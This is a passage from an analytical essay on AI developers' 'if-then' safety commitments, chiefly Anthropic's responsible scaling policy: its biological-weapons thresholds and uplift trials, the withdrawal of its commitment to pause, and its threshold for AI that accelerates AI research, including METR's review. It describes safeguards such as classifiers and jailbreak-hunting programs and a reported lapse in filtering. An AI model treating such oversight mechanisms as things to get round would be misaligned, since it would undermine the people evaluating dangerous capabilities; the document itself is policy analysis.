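which here means fewer than 15 possible values. In a 2014 experiment Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found a dividing line of this kind. Groups often cooperated when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide.

The students kept whatever they did not contribute, so the result applies best to separate parties with their own interests, such as the German states that agreed on an emergency brake. It applies less to a single agency, which can order its departments to comply. The game also had a real threshold that the players could not see, whereas people choose a tripwire themselves. Agreeing on a line did not help much in the experiment. Players could propose a group target and pledge contributions before they paid, but when the threshold was uncertain they gave less than they had pledged.

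Dannenberg and other colleagues found a similar pattern in 2015, using a game with repeated rounds. Groups always reached the threshold when they knew what it was. They generally did worse when it was uncertain, especially if they did not know the odds, but they coped better with the uncertainty when their members committed early and credibly.

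## Anthropic's biological weapons threshold

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic promised stronger safeguards for models capable enough to help people cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon. Testing for that ability directly would mean letting untrained people try to build such a weapon, so the company has to judge it from exams, written plans and harmless laboratory work. In May 2025 it activated the safeguards although it had not determined that its newest model had reached the threshold. A year later it faced the same difficulty at a second, higher threshold, and its policy no longer had the same rule for handling doubt.

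### If-then commitments and AI Safety Levels

AI developers often set tripwires as *if-then commitments*. The developer commits to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delaying the model if those protections aren't ready. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the idea as the *responsible scaling policy*, and Anthropic adopted the first one in September 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argued for such commitments in general in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He thought people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous could still agree on what to do if it does, and developers would not have to slow down over dangers that never appeared.

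In Anthropic's policy, the "if" is a *capability threshold* and the "then" is an *AI Safety Level* (ASL), a set of safeguards loosely modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines two levels in detail. At ASL-2, the baseline, Anthropic trains models to refuse dangerous requests and guards against opportunistic thieves. At ASL-3, the safeguards must withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, from most non-state attackers. The policy requires ASL-3 when a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

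The policy does not define how much help is significant. The 2023 version relied on tests chosen in advance and a sixfold safety margin, but Anthropic dropped both in October 2024. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and the science was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. Those reasons are fair, but a test chosen in advance is harder to dispute than a written case. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of the policy, judge the written case, and both work for the company that wants to release the model.

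### Who had to prove what

Anthropic replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to show that a new model was far enough below the threshold. If it couldn't, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It had to identify the most likely routes to a catastrophe and find strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get enough help from the model, even from a version without safety training, and to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. According to a footnote, there could be a long period in which Anthropic could not show that a model was close to the threshold but could not rule it out either.

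Anthropic ran an *uplift trial*, an experiment that measures how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives an average score of 25 percent for people with only the internet and 63 percent for people who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The second score is 2.53 times the first, below the threshold of 2.8 times, or 70 percent, that Anthropic had set for this test.

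The score of 63 percent had a margin of 13 points either way, so the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0, even if the 25 percent is exact. The best estimate is below the line of 2.8, but the range includes it, so no one could prove that Opus 4 was over the line or that it was under. The outcome therefore depends on the burden of proof. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, people scored 42 percent, give or take 11 points, which puts the ratio between about 1.2 and 2.1, entirely below the line.

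Thiokol's engineers had the opposite burden on the night before Challenger's last flight, when they had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

### The decision of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. The company said in its announcement that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the stricter level, and that it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. It had been preparing for ASL-3 for some time. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require ASL-3, but that Anthropic expected a model in the near future might.

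The main new protection was a set of *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block those that could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find *jailbreaks*, ways of getting around the safeguards. To protect the weights, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its computers. Because the weights are large files, this limit makes stealing them slower and easier to notice.

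About a week before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the threats that ASL-3 security had to protect against. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the weapons danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than a theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made the change just as the standard was about to apply, when outsiders have the most difficulty telling whether a company is correcting a standard or making a concession.

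The rule on doubt otherwise worked as written. Following it also required fairly little sacrifice. Anthropic later described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable, and a false alarm would mainly have meant blocking some legitimate questions about biology. Under Marzocchi and Woo's rule for evacuations, a precaution that costs little is worth taking even if the danger is improbable. The decision is therefore good evidence that a company can act before it is certain, but weaker evidence that it would do so if that meant giving up a product.

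### Exams that models pass

Anthropic's February 2026 report compares the models it keeps under each level. The table gives the best score in each group.

| Test | ASL-3 models | ASL-2 models | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 48% | 40% | Human experts: 22% |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.89 | 0.76 | ASL-3 threshold: 0.80 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.91 | 0.64 | ASL-3 threshold: 0.80 |
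| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Above humans on all four | Below humans on all four | |

A low score on such tests used to be good evidence that a model was harmless, but a high score is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous. Anthropic gives several reasons: it does not know how skilled an attacker would be, its tests are safe substitutes for the real tasks, and experts disagree about the importance of *tacit knowledge*, practical skill learned by doing the work. Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who questioned Opus 4 over three days, thought it substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, but they also found errors serious enough to stop many people from succeeding.

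After May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to every model at least as capable as Opus 4. It reserved the planning trial for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2. This saved money, because the result for a stronger model would not have changed its safeguards. It also gave the company less reason to find out whether its most capable models had crossed the threshold.

### The wet-lab trial

The obvious way to measure tacit knowledge is to put novices in a *wet lab*, where people work with liquids and living cells. Anthropic has said it supported an extensive trial of this kind. It probably meant the trial run by Active Site, a research nonprofit, since the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, helped fund it.

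*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Both groups could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

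Participants had five tasks, three of which formed the core of the trial: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together these three resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

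| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The planned measure was success at all three core tasks, and four people with AI and five without it achieved this. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the AI group did significantly better at growing cells, with 80 percent succeeding compared with 63 percent of those without AI. People with AI also got further through the procedures and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about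 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Many participants may also have used the AI poorly, since 40 percent never showed it a picture of their work. But heavier users were not more successful at growing cells.

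These results surprised people. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to Hong and colleagues' summary, the forecasts were that 27 percent would complete the core tasks with AI and 12 percent without it.

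A company could cite this trial as evidence that its models were below the threshold, because the participants closely fit the policy's description of people with basic technical backgrounds and AI hardly helped them finish. But the trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. So few people succeeded that it would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, from about 1 in 15 to 1 in 8. The tasks were also simpler than making a weapon, and the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

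A larger trial would narrow the range, but it could not settle whether making success 1.4 times as likely counts as "significantly" helping, because the policy gives no number for that term.

### Why the evidence arrives late

The last session took place in August 2025, and participants who began with Claude Opus 4 got Opus 4.1 for the final week. By the time the results came out in February 2026, Anthropic had released several stronger models, the best of which was Opus 4.6.

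Four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running, according to an account by one of its leaders (METR, 2026). Four people needed more than a year to design the trial, test the tasks, obtain ethical approval, recruit participants and run the sessions, but a company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the well-known written biology tests, so money was less of an obstacle than time.

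The trial found that AI helped novices only a little, which may not be true of the stronger models released since. If it had found that AI helped them greatly, that would almost certainly hold for the newer models too. A slow study can therefore confirm that models have crossed a threshold, but it can hardly show that the newest model has not crossed it, as Anthropic's 2025 policy required.

METR suggests running trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests given to each model are reliable. Between trials, a company might release a model that a later trial shows to be more dangerous than expected. METR thinks a few months of this could be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten the safeguards. The company cannot tighten them once it has published the weights, because anyone can keep a copy.

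### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic (2026) calls its position a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But the test results are not enough to argue convincingly that the risk is high, and slower studies have not resolved the question. The company says its thresholds were far more ambiguous in practice than it had expected.

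Anthropic had wanted the thresholds to persuade others as well as to bind itself. When a model crossed one, the company planned to show its evidence to governments and competitors and urge them to act too. The rule on doubt made persuasion harder because it let Anthropic act without establishing that Opus 4 was dangerous, so the company had no such finding to show them. A government has less reason to regulate when a company cannot rule out a dangerous capability than when it has demonstrated one.

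The rule would also have become harder to follow at higher levels, where doubt about whether a model had crossed a threshold would have required safeguards that Anthropic thought might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, withdrawing its commitment to pause and replacing the planned higher safety levels with more general standards. It also promises in the new version to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, so they no longer depend on whether a particular model has crossed the first threshold.

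### Two thresholds, one of them reworded

The new policy covers only chemical and biological weapons, because Anthropic thinks nuclear and radiological weapons are limited more by access to materials than by knowledge. The first threshold, which the company now calls CB-1, concerns helping people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. The second, CB-2, concerns *novel* weapons, which could do more damage than existing ones and would take more expertise to develop.

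In February 2026 Anthropic said that its ASL-3 models might have crossed the first threshold, with "high uncertainty", but had not crossed the second. Some of the evidence on the second was fairly clear. When experts with doctorates used Opus 4.6 to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus, their protocols had an average of 5.6 critical failures, and the company had decided that 1.8 or more would rule out the danger. The results on six computational biology tasks were less reassuring, because the model passed the tasks' lower threshold on all six and the upper one on three.

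The second threshold originally covered models able to "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, develop weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes like COVID-19. On 26 May 2026 Anthropic reworded it to cover models that can substitute for the rare experts whose absence is the main obstacle to developing such weapons. A model must now enable a well-funded team to do the whole job, from design to release, which would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists.

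Anthropic said the new wording better matched the danger it was worried about. The wording is more specific, and it is stricter in one respect because it covers weapons about as damaging as COVID-19 as well as far worse ones. But a model now has to be more capable to meet the threshold, because replacing an expert throughout a project is much more than giving significant help. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also noticed that the company's thresholds had changed from simple statements to more detailed ones. He complained that Anthropic conceded some of his objections in its August risk report without changing its conclusions.

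Two weeks after the rewording, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected users and Claude Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the second threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the wording it had just replaced. Mythos 5 might still have fallen short of the old threshold, which required a worse catastrophe, but Anthropic would have had a harder time saying so.

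Anthropic has not shown that its reason for the rewording came from outside its own test results. The Women's Health Initiative's board applied that standard to changes in its stopping rule. Testing of Mythos 5 was probably well advanced by late May, and the change log contains only a one-line reason.

The 2026 policy also changed the burden of proof. Under the 2025 policy, a company this unsure about the next threshold would have struggled to show that its model was far enough below it, and would then have had to act as though the model had crossed it. The 2026 policy does not repeat that rule. It requires Anthropic to report whether it believes a model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic could sincerely believe that a model has not crossed while still being too unsure to rule out the danger.

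Anthropic did not declare that Fable 5 had crossed the second threshold, but it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. If a model crosses that threshold, the policy calls for extending the ASL-3 protections to more uses, and blocking nearly the whole subject goes at least that far. Anthropic had warned in February that broad restrictions could hold back useful medical research, and it deserves credit for accepting that risk. But a protection is easier to withdraw when no declared crossing requires it, which is one argument for adding intermediate levels. Declaring a crossing would also have committed Anthropic to recommending to policymakers how to detect and respond to the most worrying threats.

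For Mythos 5.1, the next version, Anthropic again judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of the second threshold, and it kept the same biological safeguards for the public version. It now said plainly that the model had crossed the first threshold. Its confidence about this had grown gradually, along with the models' abilities. In May 2025 it could not rule this out, in February 2026 it was highly uncertain, and in June it treated Mythos 5 as having crossed. Anthropic did not have to wait for proof because the protections were already in place.

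Those protections had a gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that, according to the August risk report, the company had left the filters off its contractors' conversations for eleven months. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the danger was presumably smaller too. But no one could have discovered this failure by arguing over whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold, because the failure was in carrying out the protections.

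## Anthropic's withdrawal of its commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing if a model crossed a threshold that required safeguards the company didn't have. It had promised to stop training or hold the model back until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic didn't have to pause Claude Opus 4, because the ASL-3 safeguards were ready in time. The safeguards for the next level were much further off, and Anthropic withdrew the promise before declaring that any model needed them.

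### What the company had promised

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote in bold type that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government proposals, called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy and stressed that the company was acting unilaterally.

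A narrow escape clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. The company would consult governments and, as far as possible, publish its reasons. Ordinary competition did not qualify. To avoid a race to the bottom, Anthropic wrote that it would not be acceptable for its models to be dangerous just because other companies' models were.

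The second version, from October 2024, had a footnote with a much wider clause. Under the wording still in force in 2025, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic's own models would then add little to the total danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge that danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

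Anthropic's board could also amend the policy at any time after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission. Anthropic could therefore release itself from its commitment, unlike Schelling's buyer, who could be released only by a third party who was hard to reach.

### What version 3.0 changed

| | 2023 | 2024 to early 2026 | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
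| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Use equivalent interim measures or, failing that, withdraw the model and pause training | Assess the risk, publish the reasoning and decide |
| What allows Anthropic to carry on | An extreme emergency | A competitor passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards | No special condition, except in two narrow cases |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help create novel biological weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to use extended ASL-3 protections. It recommends that every developer go further and make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to misuse or steal such a model. That would probably require security that can keep out state-backed hackers, which Anthropic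 no longer promises to achieve alone.

The company kept its ASL-3 protections, its responsible scaling officer, its channel for anonymous complaints and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its own procedures. It added two kinds of public document. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists goals that are "not hard commitments", though Anthropic will grade itself on them publicly. One goal is to research unconventional ways of keeping out the world's best-resourced attackers. Another is to make its internal testers better at finding jailbreaks than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them.

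Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a *Risk Report* on its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. The report must state the overall level of risk, discuss whether any model has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. If the justification depends heavily on the danger competitors would create anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

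Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Both cases put the burden of proof on those who would delay. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies, and it may continue when it can't tell. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to act if it was unsure about a model's abilities.

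### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of the policy, explained his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. He works for the company and is married to one of its founders, so he is not neutral, but he concedes a good deal to his critics.

Karnofsky's argument begins with the next level of safeguards, which staff generally understood to mean protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic noted in its announcement that RAND, a think tank, had called its own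 highest standard for protecting weights "currently not possible".

Declaring a crossing would therefore have forced Anthropic to halt or slow down drastically on its own. Karnofsky thought this would badly damage the company and do the public little good. The people assessing the models knew the consequences of declaring a crossing, and he felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. But he doesn't think Anthropic reached unreasonable conclusions.

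Anthropic could have paused anyway to raise the alarm. Karnofsky expects that this would fail while the evidence is ambiguous, because governments would think Anthropic was raising a false alarm, and competitors would use the pause to raise money and recruit. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances and has listed them in a private document, but he isn't confident enough in the list to make it a commitment. The list may guide him, but people outside the company can't hold Anthropic to it because they can't see it.

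Critics replied that Anthropic had some influence over how others would react. One commenter on LessWrong complained that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly disparaged the idea of a pause and then treated the lack of political support as fixed. An Anthropic employee pointed to the company's support for regulation and its funding of political groups that favor it.

Karnofsky also argues that ambitious but achievable goals produce more safety than absolute ones. Making models resistant to jailbreaks took cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he thinks they gave it because the policy had made this a public goal. The ASL-3 security goal was less successful. Some staff thought it meant stopping even sophisticated insiders with access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic, while others had in mind a standard Anthropic would probably have met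 anyway. The next security level was so far out of reach that teams could only try long shots, or make small improvements and hope they would not need to meet it soon. He compares this to running five kilometers, which he does faster when he tries to beat his personal record than when he tries to beat the world record.

That argument is persuasive about how to get people to work hard, but a tripwire also has to stop them when hard work isn't enough. The comparison to a runner is also weak because missing a personal record doesn't endanger anyone.

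### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast like Odysseus. He cited the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who had once told a skeptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that the skeptic had evidently not read the policy. Hubinger answered that he had been describing what the policy required and had not claimed that it would never change.

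Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share a user's private messages, then uses its right to amend the privacy policy to share them. He also recalled that he and Hubinger had set up a prediction market on whether the commitments would ever force a pause, and that the market made no exception for a change of policy. That suggests both men had been thinking about what Anthropic would do, as well as what it had written.

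Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, but in 2023 it expected most changes to be "incremental", such as adding a level or adjusting a test. Removing the commitment to pause was a much larger change. A commenter, aysja, made a similar objection and said that people had chosen careers because of the promise. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

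Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) collects further reactions. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, admitted that the early text and many staff statements had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He said this "reflected pretty poor judgement" and counted himself among those at fault. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked when the company had decided that the commitments depended on a favorable environment. Thomas knew of no single moment, but said staff had access to early discussion of something like the new policy by January 2025.

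Karnofsky began pushing for the change the next month. For about a year, outsiders were relying on a commitment that Anthropic's main adviser on the policy wanted to drop. The change was only a proposal until the board approved it shortly before the announcement. But anyone deciding whether to work for Anthropic, or whether voluntary promises made regulation less urgent, would have wanted to know about the proposal.

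Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on and should lose trust as a result, although he thinks an open withdrawal is better than a quiet breach later. Neither he nor Habryka wants the company to pause merely because it once said it would. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy because it was unworkable. Their position is consistent with Kydland and Prescott's argument, because other people had already made choices expecting the promise to hold.

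### The effect on other commitments

The withdrawal may also change what people expect of Anthropic's next promise. Mowshowitz recalls that Anthropic had earlier given many people the impression that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did. He now wants the company to say it "intends" to do things rather than that it has "committed" to them. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause, and its training delay in late 2026 is a possible test.

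In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), written for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar policies, many modeled on Anthropic's. They worry that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports. Karnofsky replies that no leading company would have paused for long under such a policy, so admitting this does little harm. He also thinks that abandoning the promise at the last possible moment would have sent a worse signal.

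He is right about the timing. Mayor de Blasio dropped New York's threshold only after it had closed the schools, whereas Anthropic changed its rule before the rule required a halt. But the company changed it partly because it could see that keeping it would soon become burdensome. That gives people a reason to expect that an AI developer will drop a similar promise once it looks burdensome to keep.

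Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favorably. They compare three options. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and then used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much danger its own models added. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and reported more, which they think was best. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they think a pause would have been a credible warning. They think a report that called the risk unacceptable while defending a release would cause less alarm.

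Chris Painter of METR raised a related worry in a *Time* interview that Mowshowitz quotes. Without a line that triggers a halt, danger could build up slowly with no single moment that sets off an alarm, which is the same difficulty the self-torturer had with his dial.

### Whether assessments become more candid

Karnofsky's central claim is that people will assess risk more honestly if the answer can't shut down their company's work. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 fits this claim, because it acted as though Opus 4 had crossed a threshold when doing so imposed fairly little burden. But without the commitment to pause, an honest answer also has less effect.

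Let *C* be the cost to the company of declaring a crossing, and *B* the harm that the declaration would prevent if the model is dangerous. As with evacuations, a company that weighs both will declare a crossing only if the probability of danger exceeds *C*/*B*. Suppose a halt costs $12 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm. The company then won't declare a crossing until it is 60 percent sure of the danger. If a declaration without a halt costs $1 billion and still prevents $10 billion of harm, the threshold falls to 10 percent. But if the declaration prevents only $1.5 billion of harm because development continues, the threshold is 67 percent. Karnofsky's claim therefore depends on declarations still doing some good without a halt.

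A declared crossing could still bring regulation, lawsuits or lost customers, so other pressures remain. In aysja's view, the pressure Karnofsky described was a reason to doubt that Anthropic could govern itself, and the company had responded by committing to even less. Karnofsky replied that feeling pressure doesn't prove a failure of governance, because people always feel some pressure not to admit mistakes. But clinical trials usually address this pressure by having a separate committee read the results, while the sponsor still bears the cost of stopping. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve both the risk assessment and the decision to go ahead.

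The record since February is mixed. Anthropic has been open about its uncertainty over the biological thresholds, but it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the reworded second threshold even though a crossing no longer meant a halt. If fear of a halt had been the main pressure against declaring a crossing, that pressure should have been much weaker by then. The judgment may also be correct, so it can't show on its own whether the assessment was candid.

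A better test would give independent reviewers the unredacted evidence on models from before and after the change, and ask for their risk estimates before showing them Anthropic's. If Anthropic's assessments have become more candid, its estimates should be closer to the reviewers' for the later models. Later revisions would also help, because an unbiased assessor's estimates of danger should not systematically rise as the assessor learns more about a model. A run of upward revisions would suggest that the first estimates were too low. It would be especially convincing evidence of candor if Anthropic called a risk high before an accident or an outside investigation had exposed it.

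Such tests need outsiders with access, and Anthropic guarantees a full external review only when a risk report both covers a model able to speed up research dramatically and omits information important for judging the risk. Otherwise, Williams and Freund complain, Anthropic is "grading its own homework". Karnofsky replies that this kind of review is new and that suitable reviewers are hard to find, partly because Anthropic's employees have friends at the nonprofits best placed to do it and could become major donors to them. He would have preferred to require review somewhat earlier, and said in February that a review of the current risk report was already under way. Reviewers may publish their disagreements, but the policy doesn't oblige Anthropic to change its decision.

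## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic guarantees a full external review only for models that cross another capability threshold, for AI that can do the work of AI researchers or greatly speed it up. The company watches for this ability because faster progress could bring on every other danger before safeguards are ready. Anthropic also wants its models to have this ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

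### Replacing a junior researcher or doubling the pace

Anthropic first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) had two. A model would cross the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the upper one if it could dramatically accelerate *effective scaling*, the combined growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic later described this acceleration as compressing two years of progress into one.

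A company can test a new model against the entry-level threshold before release by giving it the work it gives to new staff. But a model that does nine tenths of the job in minutes and needs help with the rest has not fully automated it, even if the people using it now work several times faster. The upper threshold would catch that speedup, since it depends on how fast AI improves and not on who does the work. It is harder to apply because the rate of progress can't be measured from a single model. The company needs a run of models, an earlier period to compare them with, and some way to tell what caused the change.

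The July 2026 policy has no separate threshold for entry-level work. Anthropic will now consider the threshold met in either of two situations. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, which is far more demanding than replacing one junior researcher. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

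- Anthropic observes or expects AI abilities to improve at double the earlier pace.
- It is plausible that automated research is substantially responsible, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

The word "expect" makes the threshold easier to trigger by letting Anthropic act before a doubling shows up in its results, and "plausible" means that nobody has to prove the cause. But the new pace must be double what the company would otherwise expect and also double the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. This second requirement makes the threshold harder to reach if Anthropic has progressed quickly in the past.

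The July revision also specified that the threshold is not met if AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 15 points a year on some index of ability. New ideas have become harder to find, so the gain would now be 7 points without AI's help, but with it the gain is still 15. AI has roughly doubled the pace, but the threshold is not met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of *recursive self-improvement*, in which better AI speeds up the building of still better AI, and that a steady pace might simply continue. It gave a fuller reason for this change than for rewording its biological threshold in May. But in the example, AI already accounts for about half of Anthropic's progress, and the company would have reached that point without any warning from the threshold.

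Anthropic had also revised the definition in April. The July version took effect a week before 15 July, the date of the models that METR later judged. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It adds that an earlier or more easily measured threshold with milder consequences might be sensible, which is roughly what the old entry-level threshold was.

### How much a doubling requires

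Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so together they grow ninefold. At double the pace, two years of growth happen in one, so the combined increase is 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three normal years of improvement in one.

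Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the calculation further. She works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them, and she assumes that the two matter about equally. Algorithmic progress is then proportional to

√(*L* × *E*),

where *L* is the amount of research labor and *E* the computing power for experiments. If *E* does not grow faster than before, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress requires nine times the labor. Cotra's range for the increase in algorithmic progress is two to three times, which means four to nine times the labor. She raises her estimate to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and calls the figure very uncertain.

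On the same assumptions, even an overall pace of 1.5 times normal requires algorithms to improve twice as fast and labor to quadruple. The company would therefore have transformed much of its research before it reached the threshold.

Staff impressions are consistent with a large effect but can't measure it. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer by the second quarter of 2026, and says this is almost certainly more than the true gain in productivity. Faster individual work also may not speed up research by the same amount, because ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful, and a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to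 wait for a long training run.

### METR's review of the February case

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this argument rested on the model's inability to do entry-level researchers' jobs. The evidence included internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff who used the model.

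METR found in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The survey had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one person's missing answer as a "no". The more serious objection was that a model that can't replace a junior researcher, and so can't replace a whole team, might still speed the team up a great deal. Anthropic had used a test suited to its old, lower threshold to argue that it was below the upper one, but a company could pass that test and still have crossed the upper threshold.

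METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research. That evidence supports the February conclusion, but Anthropic could not have used it at the time. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

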